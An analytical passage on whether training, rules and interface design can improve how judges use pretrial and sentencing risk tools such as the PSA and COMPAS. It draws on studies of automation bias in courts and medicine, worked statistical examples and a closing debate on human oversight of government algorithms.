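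Most of the difficulties judges describe have causes other than a lack of training. Dressel and Mahoney (2013), in *Pretrial Justice in Criminal Cases*, report a discussion among 36 judges from 22 states and the District of Columbia, who met in 2012 at the National Judicial College, which trains judges. The judges named ten obstacles to good decisions about release. One was a lack of education, and a course might also help with another, comfort with old courthouse habits. The other eight included missing lawyers at first hearings, crowded dockets and a lack of money for pretrial services. Dressel was the college's president and the judges were there to take a course, so both were probably more likely to overrate education than to underrate it.

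### Mistakes about what the score means

Training addresses scoring errors most directly, because someone can look up the right answer. It is hard to tell whether clerks have learned to score correctly. A court can ask two clerks to score the same files, but the percentage on which they agree can be misleading.

Take 100 files in which each clerk marks 10 current charges as violent, with only 6 charges in common. The clerks agree on 92 of the 100 files, which sounds excellent. But most charges are plainly non-violent, and two clerks who each marked 10 files at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between scorers, removes the part expected by chance:

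kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These clerks are only a little over halfway from 0 to 1 on the item that decides whether a defendant gets a violence flag. Teaching them the definition would probably raise the figure, though this is inferred from the cause of the error, not from a trial.

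Training clerks to score perfectly does not fix errors in the records they use. If a database still lists a charge that the prosecutor has dropped, a well-trained clerk will add points for it. In Boone County, those points would be enough to raise the supervision level of the defendant in the laptop case.

Judges can also misunderstand which outcome a score predicts. At the 2012 meeting, a few judges who knew risk tools complained that the tools did not give a separate risk of violent offences after release, which worried them most. Dressel and Mahoney confirm that the tools of that time combined missed hearings and new offences into a single risk of "pretrial failure". A judge might have taken a high score as a sign of danger when the defendant was someone who forgets court dates. Because the PSA reports separate scores, a trainer can explain the difference in a few minutes, but with a combined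 score the trainer can only warn judges that it is ambiguous.

A more common mistake is probably to read "high risk" as "likely to offend". Boone County's matrix lists a 74% chance of staying arrest-free for defendants with a new-crime score of 5, such as the laptop defendant. A judge who has never seen that figure might take 5 out of 6 to mean a risk of about 83%. In the example below, the judge thinks a new arrest is twice as bad as jailing someone until trial, so she detains anyone whose risk is above 50%.

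| | Her guess from "5 out of 6" | Boone County's published rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a new arrest | 83% | 26% |
| Her threshold for detention | 50% | 50% |
| Her order | Jail | Release |
| Expected arrests per 100 such people, if released | 83 | 26 |

She has the same values in both columns but different knowledge. The published rate comes from people whom judges released, so the true risk for everyone with a 5 may be somewhat higher, but it would have to be nearly double the published rate to change her order. One training slide could correct this mistake. Training should also explain the word "high", since nearly half the people in New York's high COMPAS band had no new arrest.

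The last mistake of this kind is using a score designed for planning treatment to set the length of a sentence. Judge Babler shortened Paul Zilly's prison term after one of the creators of COMPAS testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. This resembles a before-and-after test of teaching a judge what a tool is for, but it involves only one judge, and Zilly's lawyer was also arguing for a shorter sentence. Training can do less for a judge who knows the tool's purpose and still believes that dangerous people should serve longer, because she disagrees with the rule and isn't missing a fact that a trainer could supply.

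### Warnings printed on the report

The warnings that Wisconsin's Supreme Court required in *Loomis* are a very brief form of training, included in every presentence report that contains a COMPAS score. *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested them on 878 Americans who had served on juries or had similar experience. The participants judged fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years.

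The warnings changed how likely participants thought reoffending was and how confident they felt, but not their decisions on bail. Participants got no better at picking out the defendants who went on to reoffend. Engel and Grgić-Hlača then tried putting the warnings in plain language, telling participants how inaccurate the machine's predictions were, dropping a step in which people first decided without the machine's advice, and using more cases of violent crime. None of these variations made much difference to the result.

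A warning can change someone's risk estimate without changing their decision. Someone who grants bail only when the risk is below 50% will still refuse it if a warning lowers their estimate from 70% to 60%. The *Loomis* warnings also give readers no reason to adjust a defendant's score in one direction rather than the other.

Stronger measures changed behaviour, but for the worse. Feedback and payment for correct answers had a small, only weakly significant effect. When the researchers also added strong graphical warnings, participants followed the machine's advice less often, specifically in the cases where the advice was closer to the truth, so they had learned to distrust the machine but not to recognise when distrust was warranted.

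This is direct evidence on the warnings, but the conditions differed from those in a Wisconsin courtroom. The participants were not judges, they decided bail whereas the warnings apply to sentencing, and their decisions affected nobody's freedom. A judge might take an instruction from her state's Supreme Court more seriously than they did, or she might stop reading a paragraph she has seen in hundreds of reports.

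### Over-reliance after a 20-hour course

Research on aviation, medicine and the military suggests why information alone may do little against automation bias. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which attributed the bias to how people allocate their attention. It also cites a 2012 review of automated support, mainly in medicine, which found that relying on such support too much may lead people to adopt incorrect judgments. If attention is the cause, telling a commissioner that reports can be wrong addresses only part of the problem, because he may already know this and still have no time to check them in a hearing of three to seven minutes.

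The closest recent tests of trained professionals come from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

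Doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. This gap is averaged over six cases, only three of which had errors in the flawed set. If the errors did not lower scores on the other three, the drop on the cases with errors was about 28 points. Doctors could choose whether to look at the recommendations, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups did.

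A fairly long course with a section on this danger did not make doctors immune, though it may have helped. The researchers randomised the errors, not the training, and every participant had taken the course, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), states that the aim was to measure automation bias, not to test a cure for it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, on a related trial with 60 trained doctors, states that it is unknown whether such training improves reasoning.

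*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial, tested an aid for doctors who had already had AI training. The 72 doctors worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy record and, for each case, a numerical rating with a coloured traffic light, which the researchers had derived from three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 points higher. The aid showed doctors which recommendations to doubt, which training cannot do for cases that have not yet arrived. Courts would struggle to copy it, because although a second model can spot a wrong diagnosis, two risk tools that agree about a defendant may both be wrong about what he will do.

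Experience is also a kind of training, and the evidence for it is a little more encouraging. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a much stronger protective effect of seniority in breast imaging, but its sample was only 20 residents.

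Training judges to catch a wrong forecast is likely to be hard, because they cannot check whether a defendant will be arrested next month the way a radiologist can check a suggestion against the image. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer more to a machine's output as it becomes harder to verify. The facts that go into the score are a better target for training, because a judge or defence lawyer can check them, for example by confirming that a conviction on the report belongs to the defendant.

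Practice with planted errors would suit that task. Trainers could give judges twenty invented reports, a few of which list someone else's conviction or a dismissed charge, and then show them what they missed. A 2026 review of AI in sepsis care, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, recommends that doctors train on similar simulations and make their own assessment before seeing the AI's. These recommendations do not come from a trial. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), researchers piloted a lecture on AI's limits followed by a chatbot exercise, but the participants were second-year medical students.

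This research may exaggerate how much automation bias affects judges. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they knew nothing about, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias had experts doing work that fitted their jobs, and the studies of this kind that did find bias had much weaker evidence for it. Judges' frequent overrides also suggest that the bias is weaker in court. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. A court could therefore spend a lot of training time on a bias that its judges have only mildly.

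### Two weeks of economics

A course can change what judges do, but the clearest evidence comes from training in economics rather than risk tools. From 1976 to 1998, the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges ran an intensive two-week programme for sitting judges. It housed them at a beachside hotel and paid their expenses, with substantial funding from pro-business foundations and corporations. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended.

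*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) compared judges' rulings before and after the course with those of colleagues who attended in other years. The comparison is fairly convincing because the course was oversubscribed for years and admitted judges in the order they applied, which limited their control over when they attended. Courts also assign cases more or less at random, so attending should not have changed the cases a judge heard.

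According to the 2024 manuscript, judges who had taken the course used more economic language in their opinions. Appeal judges became about 16 percentage points more likely to vote against federal labour and environmental agencies. Trial judges became about 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison, and the sentences they imposed grew by roughly a fifth.

The votes against regulators would have pleased the donors, but not all of the course's effects were what they had paid for. Manne had pitched the course to corporations largely on its value for antitrust law, where Ash and colleagues found mostly noisy results from a small number of cases. Few people could have predicted the harsher sentencing, because the course did not emphasise criminal law and economic theory could support either longer or shorter terms. The increase in prison sentences was about 8 points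 for non-drug crimes, but smaller and statistically insignificant for drug crimes. Milton Friedman, who lectured on the course, used to begin with the case for legalising drugs.

The syllabus included basic statistics, but graduates' opinions contained no more statistical language than before, and perhaps less. That should worry anyone who wants to teach judges about error rates. The judges seem to have acquired an outlook more than a set of techniques. Opinions are an imperfect measure of what they learned, though, since a judge can understand a percentage without writing about it.

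Some doubt remains about whether attendance caused these changes. Judges' votes on regulatory agencies seemed to shift in the three years before they attended, though this pattern disappeared under several alternative methods. Ash and colleagues also could not rule out that sentencing was already changing in a more complicated way. The method measures effects only in the first few years, and it cannot show how judges who never signed up would have reacted.

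A three-hour session on the PSA is a much weaker intervention than two weeks of teaching by Milton Friedman, and might not change judges' decisions at all. If it does, the direction of the change will depend on what the teacher emphasises. A course from a company that sells risk scores, or from a non-profit that wants counties to adopt them, could lead judges to use the scores more without making their forecasts more accurate. Judges would then agree with the tool more often because the course had persuaded them, and a court could easily mistake that for better judging.

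### What no course reaches

Training changes how a judge interprets a score, but it does not make the score more informative. Virginia's tool was only slightly better than guessing, so training could at most persuade judges to give its scores little weight.

Training can teach a judge that a recommendation reflects someone else's policy choice. In Kentucky, knowing how little separates a score of 13 from a score of 14 might have made a judge more willing to depart from the recommendation near the cutoff. But the next defendant who scored 14 would still have come to court without a recommendation, and the cutoff would have stayed the same until the legislature moved it.

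Training may not remove a judge's fear of blame, because she may already know everything the course teaches and still fear the criticism that follows a bad release, especially before an election. The judges at the 2012 meeting said that courts keep their old practices partly because setting a high bail protects judges from public criticism. Training could even make a cautious judge more cautious, because after a course on what "high risk" means, she can no longer say that she didn't understand the warning.

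The same judges described what happens when a county can offer only jail. They were especially frustrated by "frequent fliers", people whom police repeatedly arrest for petty theft or urinating in public, many of them mentally ill or addicted. Sometimes a short jail sentence becomes the default because nothing else has worked. A course on COMPAS could teach a judge to recognise from the needs scales that such a person should have treatment, but she probably knew that already, and the course does not create a treatment place.

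Even when a tool's formula is secret, as with COMPAS, a trainer can teach judges its local error rates. From these, a judge can learn how often the tool is wrong about people in the defendant's risk band, but not why it might be wrong about that defendant.

#### Learning without results

People usually improve at forecasting by finding out when they were wrong. A bail judge finds out only about the people she releases (the selective labels problem), so her experience can confirm a false belief for decades.

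In the mid-Atlantic city, the weaker judges gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses. In a made-up example of how such a belief survives, a judge thinks half of all out-of-state defendants will miss court, when the true figure is 20%. Out of 100 such defendants, she jails 90 and releases the 10 who seem most reliable, and 2 of them miss court. She expected those 10 to do better than the rest, so the result doesn't make her doubt her belief. Of the 90 in jail, 72 would have come back to court, but she never learns this. If she had released all 100, she would have seen 20 miss court instead of the 50 she expected.

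In a 2018 study, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked online participants to predict reoffending. Participants received feedback, which critics thought made the test unrealistic, Scientific American reported. Dressel replied that her participants might have no experience with criminal justice, while people who make such predictions for a living do. Her reply is fair about knowledge of courts and crime but less convincing about forecasting, because a judge doesn't see whether the people she jailed would have reoffended if released.

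A course can partly make up for missing feedback with results from elsewhere. If a judge sees that colleagues in the same building release many more people, with no more crime, she has some reason to reconsider. But she can also decide that her defendants are different, and she will see nothing in her own courtroom that proves her wrong. Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment also suggests caution, since participants received feedback and hardly improved.

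### Could better training make things worse?

Training is cheap, and for clerks it should surely do some good even if it cannot fix everything. Whether it helps judges depends on whether they learn to tell good advice from bad or just to follow advice more often. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) separates the two by defining appropriate reliance as the ability to "discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice" and to act on the difference.

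An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how the overall figures can hide a loss. Some participants saw only an AI's overall recommendation, while others also saw explanations and a breakdown of the advice by type of evidence.

| Share of trials | Recommendation only | With breakdown and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was right | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Rejected the advice when it was wrong | 43.8% | 35.4% |
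| Responded correctly overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The overall result improved although people became worse at catching errors. This happened because the AI was usually right. The percentages imply that its advice was correct in about 75% of trials, so the gain on good advice outweighed the loss on bad advice. If q is the share of advice that is correct, the change in correct responses, in percentage points, is:

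change = 9.6 × q − 8.4 × (1 − q)

This is positive only if q is above about 47%, so a course that had the same effect on judges would do harm whenever the advice was wrong more than about half the time.

Advice to be strict with a high scorer can easily fall below that level. If strict treatment counts as correct only for the 26% of people in Boone County with a score of 5 who are arrested again, the formula gives a loss of about 3.7 points. This calculation weighs a new arrest and needless detention equally, so someone who considers a new arrest far worse might still accept that loss. The experiment also tested a display, not a course, but a lesson that makes judges feel they understand the tool could produce the same harmful pattern.

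A course may also narrow what judges consider. Green and Chen (2020) warn that risk scores could make officials more attentive to risk at the expense of other values, and a three-hour course on risk is unlikely to counter that.

Training judges to be suspicious of the tool can also do harm. In the mid-Atlantic city, the tool predicted well and most judges made worse decisions when they overrode it, so a course that encouraged more overrides would probably have led to more missed hearings and arrests. In Virginia, where the tool was weak, the same course might have done no harm. A county needs to know how well its tool works locally before it decides whether judges should trust it more or less.

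### The trial that is missing

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned judges to training on a risk tool. The Dane County trial randomised whether the commissioner saw a report, and the medical trials randomised errors or visual aids, so none of them measures how training affects judges.

Such a trial would have to randomise judges instead of hearings, because a judge cannot forget her training for every second case. That makes it expensive. Hearings before the same judge resemble one another, so they carry less information than the same number spread over many judges. With m hearings per judge, and a share r of the variation in decisions that comes from differences between judges, the effective number is:

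effective hearings = total hearings / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Assuming r is 5%, 8,000 hearings split evenly among 40 judges provide only as much information as about 730 independent hearings. Researchers would need about 2,000 independent hearings, and so roughly 110 judges with 200 hearings each, to detect a change of 5.6 percentage points in agreement, the size of the report's influence in Dane County. The mid-Atlantic city had 62 judges, so several courts would have to join, though records of each judge's decisions before the course could reduce the number of judges needed.

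Judges' agreement with the tool would be the easiest outcome to measure but the least useful. The trial should record separately how often judges follow correct advice and how often they reject incorrect advice. Researchers can plant errors, such as a false conviction, in practice files but not in real defendants' reports. In real cases, they would compare missed hearings, new arrests and needless detention between trained and untrained judges. They would also need to withhold the report in some hearings to see whether training changed how much the report influenced judges or just made them more lenient or strict in general.

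The follow-up should last at least a year. Virginia's judges used their tool less as time passed, so a test in the week after a course could badly overstate the course's effect. Judges may also check reports more carefully than usual if they know that researchers are counting their mistakes. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) models judges' response to a tool as dependent on the design of the experiment.

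Until someone runs such a trial, the answers below rest partly on the cause of each failure and partly on evidence from other settings.

| Failure | Cause | Can training reach it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring errors | Misread definitions, faulty records | Yes for definitions, no for records | Inferred from the cause |
| Mistaking the outcome predicted | Unclear or merged scores | Yes, if the tool separates outcomes | Judges' complaints in Dressel and Mahoney |
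| Reading "high" as "likely" | No knowledge of local rates | Yes for beliefs, uncertain for orders | Lay people's estimates moved but bail decisions did not, in Engel and Grgić-Hlača |
| Using a treatment score to set a sentence | Ignorance of the tool's purpose | Yes, unless the judge rejects the rule | Zilly's shorter sentence |
| Accepting wrong advice | Little time or means to check | Partly, and better for facts than forecasts | Flawed advice misled doctors after a 20-hour course |
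| Weak prediction | Too little information in the score | No | Virginia's tool |
| A threshold set by others | Law or local policy | No | Kentucky's cutoff |
| Blame and elections | Uneven cost of mistakes to the judge | No | More detention of high scorers before elections |
| No alternative to jail | Missing programmes and money | No | Judges' accounts in Dressel and Mahoney |
| A secret method | The company withholds the weights | No, except for error rates | COMPAS |
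| No feedback on detained people | Nobody can observe what they would have done | Only through results from other judges | Inferred from the cause; feedback had a small effect on lay people |

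## What can rules and design do where training fails?

Training cannot make a weak tool predict better or move a badly placed threshold. Legislatures, courts and agencies can address these problems directly by changing what a judge must do with a recommendation, what the judge sees, and who checks the tool. The evidence for most of these changes is thin, and some give the tool more power over the judge's order.

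### Presumptive rules and written reasons

Under a presumptive rule, the recommendation applies unless the judge gives a reason to depart from it. Such a rule targets judges who understand a score and still refuse the release it supports, out of habit or fear of blame. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan (2020) propose two versions for sentencing. A state could recommend no jail or prison for the lowest-risk offenders, rather than only noting that they are low risk, as it might now. It could also require judges to state a "cogent reason" on the record whenever they disregard a low-risk result. Both proposals favour leniency, because a judge would have to explain imprisoning a low-risk person but not sparing a high-risk one.

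Such a requirement can be weak. In Kentucky, judges could satisfy it with two words. Garrett and Monahan accept this and suggest that sentencing commissions periodically review how cogent judges' reasons are. They also suggest adding a drop-down menu of common reasons to Virginia's sentencing software, such as the lack of a suitable local programme. If judges in one area chose that reason in half of their refusals, the state would know where to spend money. But a menu would also let judges refuse with a click, so it would do more to reveal why they refuse than to make them reconsider.

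New Jersey has a more structured system. Its matrix, reproduced in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022), converts PSA scores into conditions that range from release on recognizance to electronic monitoring or home detention. The accompanying instructions recommend against release for a murder charge, whatever the scores. Garrett and Monahan report that the state's pretrial jail population fell from almost 9,000 in 2016 to about 5,000 at the end of 2018, and they think the structured framework may be one reason. (They give the fall as 55%, but their figures imply about 44%.) The matrix probably can't explain the fall alone, since Dane County also had one and its randomised trial found no significant change in days in jail. New Jersey was also reforming its whole bail system at the time, and officials there maintain that judges need not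 follow the recommendations.

The stronger the presumption in favor of the tool's recommendation, the more the tool determines the outcome. Suppose a judge would refuse 30 of 100 recommended releases, and feels strongly about 10 of them, fairly strongly about 10 and slightly about 10. If she can refuse without explanation, all 30 refusals stand. If she has to write a paragraph for each refusal, she might give up the 10 she cares least about. If a commission will read the paragraphs, she might give up 20, and if the law forbids departures, she gives up all 30. She signs all 100 orders under all four rules, but the number that go against her own view rises from 0 to 30.

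The judge first gives up the refusals she feels least sure of, and those may not be the mistaken ones. A judge with a vague but accurate suspicion that a defendant will threaten a witness may not act on it, while a judge who is wrongly certain that a defendant will flee because he has an out-of-state address will write that down. A presumption should still help on average where most overrides make outcomes worse, as they did in the mid-Atlantic city.

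Written reasons also take time. In a case about cash bail in Harris County, Texas, a federal appeals court found that judges were imposing bail on poor defendants almost automatically. The judges had departed from pretrial staff's release recommendations up to 66% of the time. The court still declined to require written reasons, because that would mean 50,000 opinions a year. At five minutes each, the opinions would take about 4,200 hours, roughly what two judges work in a year. Requiring reasons only when judges depart from a recommendation would take less time.

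Judges may also respond to a rule against one harsh order by choosing a harsher one. After Maryland's highest court adopted rules to end cash bail, its use fell by 11% in Prince George's County, but detention without bond rose by almost 15%, according to an analysis that Garrett and Monahan cite. A presumption against money bail could have the same effect unless it also covers detention.

A presumption can even arise by accident, when a judge takes a remark about research as something close to a rule. One judge told Yacoby and colleagues that the training for the PSA had asked judges to follow its recommendations so that researchers could assess the tool. One of the researchers, who had attended the training, remembered the trainers telling judges that they kept full discretion, but that nobody could evaluate the tool if judges never followed it.

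### A score without a recommendation

A court could show judges the score and leave out the recommendation. The judge would then choose the threshold herself, whereas Kentucky's legislature set it for judges in 2011. This would suit a court that trusts the forecast but not the policy behind the matrix. Kentucky's experience suggests that it would also weaken the tool's influence, which could be good or bad. Judges would also lose the protection from blame that a recommendation of leniency gives them.

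Garrett and Monahan review research in which the wording of a risk estimate also matters, with people responding differently to "20 out of 100", "20%" and "high risk". Judges tend to prefer categories, but the label doesn't show that someone had to choose where the category begins. A report could pair the category or score with a frequency, for example "score 5: about 26 in 100 released people were arrested again in this county". Researchers have not settled whether graphs help.

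### Deciding first, and advice only when it helps

Another design makes the judge record a decision before she sees the score. She has to form her own view, and the court gets a record of what she would have decided without the tool. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested this design and a version that then showed advice only when it was likely to help.

They were partly responding to a problem found in an earlier experiment, in which participants always saw the algorithm's prediction after making their own. Participants' first predictions were more accurate than the algorithm's in 36% of cases. In 32% of those cases, participants then changed their prediction for the worse, so the advice made about 12 of every 100 predictions less accurate.

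Noti and Chen used a random forest to decide when to give advice. They trained it on 6,250 predictions that people had made without help, to identify cases where the algorithm was closer to the truth than the person. Its inputs were the defendant's details, the algorithm's prediction and the person's own prediction. In the new experiment, 1,096 online participants each assessed 50 defendants, and those with the selective system saw advice about 37% of the time.

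The table applies their error rates to 1,000 defendants, of whom 300 break the terms of their release, about the same share as in the underlying data.

| | No advice | Advice always shown after a first answer | Advice shown selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| People wrongly rated as likely to violate | 368 | 266 | 160 |
| Violators wrongly rated as safe | 109 | 125 | 154 |

Selective advice produced 106 fewer false alarms than constant advice but missed 29 more violators. It is the better system unless a missed violator is more than about 3.7 times as bad as a false alarm, and a county worried mainly about violence might well think it is. Noti and Chen count selective advice as a success because it improved overall accuracy, but a court would first have to decide how much weight to give each kind of error.

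Participants also followed advice much more closely when it was rare. On a scale where 1 means adopting the algorithm's figure completely, the average influence was 0.81 with selective advice and 0.32 with constant advice. Advice that appeared at random had an average influence of 0.77, so rarity seems to matter more than quality. A judge who got advice in a third of cases might treat it almost as an order in those cases, and take the absence of advice as approval in the rest.

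Courts would find the design hard to copy. Noti and Chen used past defendants who had all been released, so they knew every outcome, whereas a court does not know what jailed defendants would have done. Making a first decision also takes time, and hearings last only a few minutes. Judges might resist leaving a record that they had wanted to detain someone but released him on the tool's advice, and that the release turned out to be a mistake.

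#### What the Dane County data support

Ben-Michael and colleagues asked the same question about real bail decisions, using interim data from the Dane County trial. They looked for two rules based on the three PSA scores, one for when to show the commissioner the report and another for when he should simply follow its recommendation.

For the first rule, they compared the commissioner's errors with and without the report among people with the same scores. They then searched for the set of scores where showing the report reduced errors most. They counted an unnecessary cash bail order and a signature bond followed by a new arrest as equally bad. To keep the rule simple, they required it to be consistent, so that a higher score could not, for example, switch the report from shown to hidden.

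The second rule is harder because when the PSA recommended a signature bond but the commissioner imposed cash bail, nobody knows how the person would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues assumed the worst about these missing outcomes. Their rule follows the PSA only for scores where doing so would beat the commissioner's decisions even under that assumption.

The two rules were much the same. The data supported showing or following the PSA only for people with the violence flag and fairly high scores for missed hearings and new arrests. Showing the PSA selectively reduced wrong decisions by about 1 in 100 compared with never showing it, and the rule for following it guaranteed an improvement of only about 4 in 1,000. Gains this small might disappear in new cases.

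In Dane County, the violence flag automatically led to a recommendation of cash bail, so following the PSA for flagged defendants means always demanding money from them. The data favour following the tool only for this group, where doing so is also most likely to put someone in jail. These defendants have the strongest claim to a judge's own decision, and a gain of 4 in 1,000 is a poor reason to take it away.

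One judge whom Yacoby and colleagues interviewed already used a similar rule, accepting the recommendation for scores of 1 and 6 and looking at the individual risk factors for scores in between. The Dane County data give some support for following the tool at the highest scores but none at the lowest.

### Explaining the score with a hypothetical

A counterfactual explanation shows how a small change in the facts would change the tool's output. For the 21-year-old accused of stealing a laptop in Boone County, it might read, "Without the pending charge, the recommendation would be Level 2 instead of Level 3." A judge who considers the pending charge weak could then give the recommendation less weight. She might also doubt the tool if one small change in the facts moved the recommendation by several levels.

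Yacoby and colleagues tested such explanations on eight sitting judges in two states, all from districts that used the PSA. The judges had served for between 3 and 26.5 years. Each thought aloud over video while deciding invented cases based on real ones from Iowa. They made a decision after seeing the PSA's recommendation, then saw the explanation and could revise their decision.

The explanations did not help. At first, judges mistook the hypothetical changes for new facts about the defendant. One saw one missed hearing instead of two and thought the record had been corrected. Others saw one box of changes that made the recommendation stricter and another that made it more lenient, and asked which applied. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored the explanations because they had to decide about the actual defendant.

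After the first four judges, the researchers added a live presentation on what the explanations meant and how to use them. Nearly all of the next four could explain the idea back to them, but understanding it still didn't affect their decisions. However, the presentation was short and the sample very small.

Yacoby and colleagues suspect a clash with legal training. Lawyers learn to ask whether a victim would have been hurt if the defendant had acted differently, not what would follow if the defendant had a different criminal record, which is a question about the tool. A judge could also mistake a hypothetical conviction for a real one and jail someone because of it.

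One more receptive judge could imagine using a hypothetical in a live hearing, for example to see how much an old missed court date mattered when the defendant had since been through treatment. That suggests letting people ask the tool their own questions instead of printing a list. A defence lawyer may be a better user than a judge, since the lawyer already wants to know which item on the report to challenge.

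### Feedback to individual judges

Judges rarely learn whether their bail and sentencing decisions were good, and Garrett and Monahan point out that successful appeals are uncommon. A court could regularly send each judge a summary of her releases, departures and results beside those of her colleagues. This would partly make up for the missing feedback on the people she jailed.

A summary of a judge's results needs many cases to be reliable. If a judge releases 200 people and 20% are arrested again, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points, so her true rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 26%. In the mid-Atlantic city, the average judge did only 2.4 points worse than the tool. Most judges would need well over 1,000 releases before a gap of that size could be distinguished from chance.

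Patterns in how judges depart from a tool show up sooner. Garrett and Monahan describe a review of more than 1,500 Chicago cases, which a journalist reported in 2016. Judges went against a new risk tool 85% of the time. In gun possession cases, they required bail for 98% of suspects, while the tool called for it in about 5%. A gap that wide on one charge looks like a disagreement about gun policy, and sending judges their figures would not settle it. The officials who set the recommendation would have to defend or change it.

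Feedback can also distort decisions. Garrett and Monahan warn that it could penalise judges in areas with few alternatives to jail. If the summary featured the agreement rate, judges might follow bad recommendations to improve their figures, and the court would in effect have a presumption in favour of the tool's recommendations that it never formally adopted. If the summary listed only new arrests, judges who detained more people would look better.

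### Testing the tool, and switching it off

Local validation can show that a tool predicts poorly, and California already requires it every three years for pretrial tools. But validation protects people only if someone has to act on a bad result, so a law could also require that a tool be suspended if it fails.

The law would have to define failure in advance. It could require a minimum AUC of 0.60, which Virginia's tool for non-violent offenders would have failed with a score of 0.579. It could also require a calibration test, which compares predicted and actual rates of rearrest. Boone County, for example, lists a 26% chance of a new arrest for people with a score of 5. If the county released 400 such people and 35% were arrested again, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because the standard error is only 2.2 percentage points. With 40 people, the standard error is 6.9 points, so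 the same result would be weak evidence of a fault in the tool. A small county, or a small ethnic group in a large one, may never produce enough cases, so the state might have to pool data or put the burden of proof on the agency, as Canada's Supreme Court did in *Ewert*.

Suspending a tool is also risky, because judges would go back to deciding alone and may do worse than a mediocre tool. Agencies that have paid for software also have a reason to choose an easy test for it. Giving independent researchers access to the data would be a useful safeguard. The First Step Act of 2018, which ordered a new risk tool for federal prisoners, requires the government to publish the tool, audit how prison staff use it and review demographic disparities every two years. But Garrett and Monahan note that the government did not release the data behind the tool's original design.

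### Public thresholds and access for the defence

Garrett and Monahan want a public process to set the cutoffs for "low" and "high". In Virginia, a public agency set the low-risk cutoff openly. An unemployed, unmarried man under 20 started with nine points, and one more made him ineligible to be recommended for diversion. Judges and probation officers knew that such men often reoffend but thought these men needed services most. Open rule-making would let people argue about this disagreement before the cutoff applied to thousands of cases, though it would not settle who was right.

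Better data may not settle which rules to use either. In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael and colleagues used the Dane County trial to look for new PSA rules that would very probably do no worse than the old ones. They could improve the violence flag by applying it to fewer people if they gave a new violent crime a low enough weight, but with a high weight the safest choice was to keep the existing rule. For the matrix that recommends cash bail or a signature bond, the data were too noisy to support any change. A committee using a trial to choose its thresholds would still have to decide how bad a violent crime is compared with an unnecessary night in jail.

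The defence has a reason to look for mistakes, so it should be given the inputs, the weights and the local error rates. A defendant will probably notice if the report lists another man's conviction, which a judge with a few minutes per case may miss. To challenge the weights, the defence also needs the formula, which Loomis never got. Garrett and Monahan cite studies in which having a lawyer at a bail hearing substantially affected release rates, although the studies did not test access to risk tools. Access would achieve little in courts like those of the mid-Atlantic city, where public defenders offered only perfunctory information.

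### Does human oversight protect a bad tool?

Ben Green, who worked on the interviews with judges and the online experiments with Chen, objects to relying on a human overseer at all. In a 2022 article, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, he argued that such policies expect people to notice when an algorithm is wrong, and that people cannot do this. The policies then legitimise flawed tools, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. Green would make agencies justify a tool before they adopt it, with evidence that people can oversee it.

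*Loomis* fits this argument because the Wisconsin court allowed the use of a secret formula that had not been tested locally, on the understanding that a judge would make the decision. The EU's oversight duties could give the same false comfort if courts treat a judge's training as proof that the tool is safe.

A defender of human oversight can admit that judges are bad at spotting wrong forecasts and still insist that a judge make the decision. A judge also hears the defendant, gives reasons and answers to a higher court. The field studies show that judges often reject the tool's advice, so they do more than sign off on it. If a court dropped the requirement for a human decision but kept the flawed tool, the defendant would be worse off.

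This reply makes a convincing case for keeping the judge, but it does not show that the tool works. Frequent overrides do not show that judges override the right recommendations, and the value of a hearing is not evidence that a score predicts anything. The reply does not refute Green's proposal, because an agency can keep the judge and still have to prove that the tool works.

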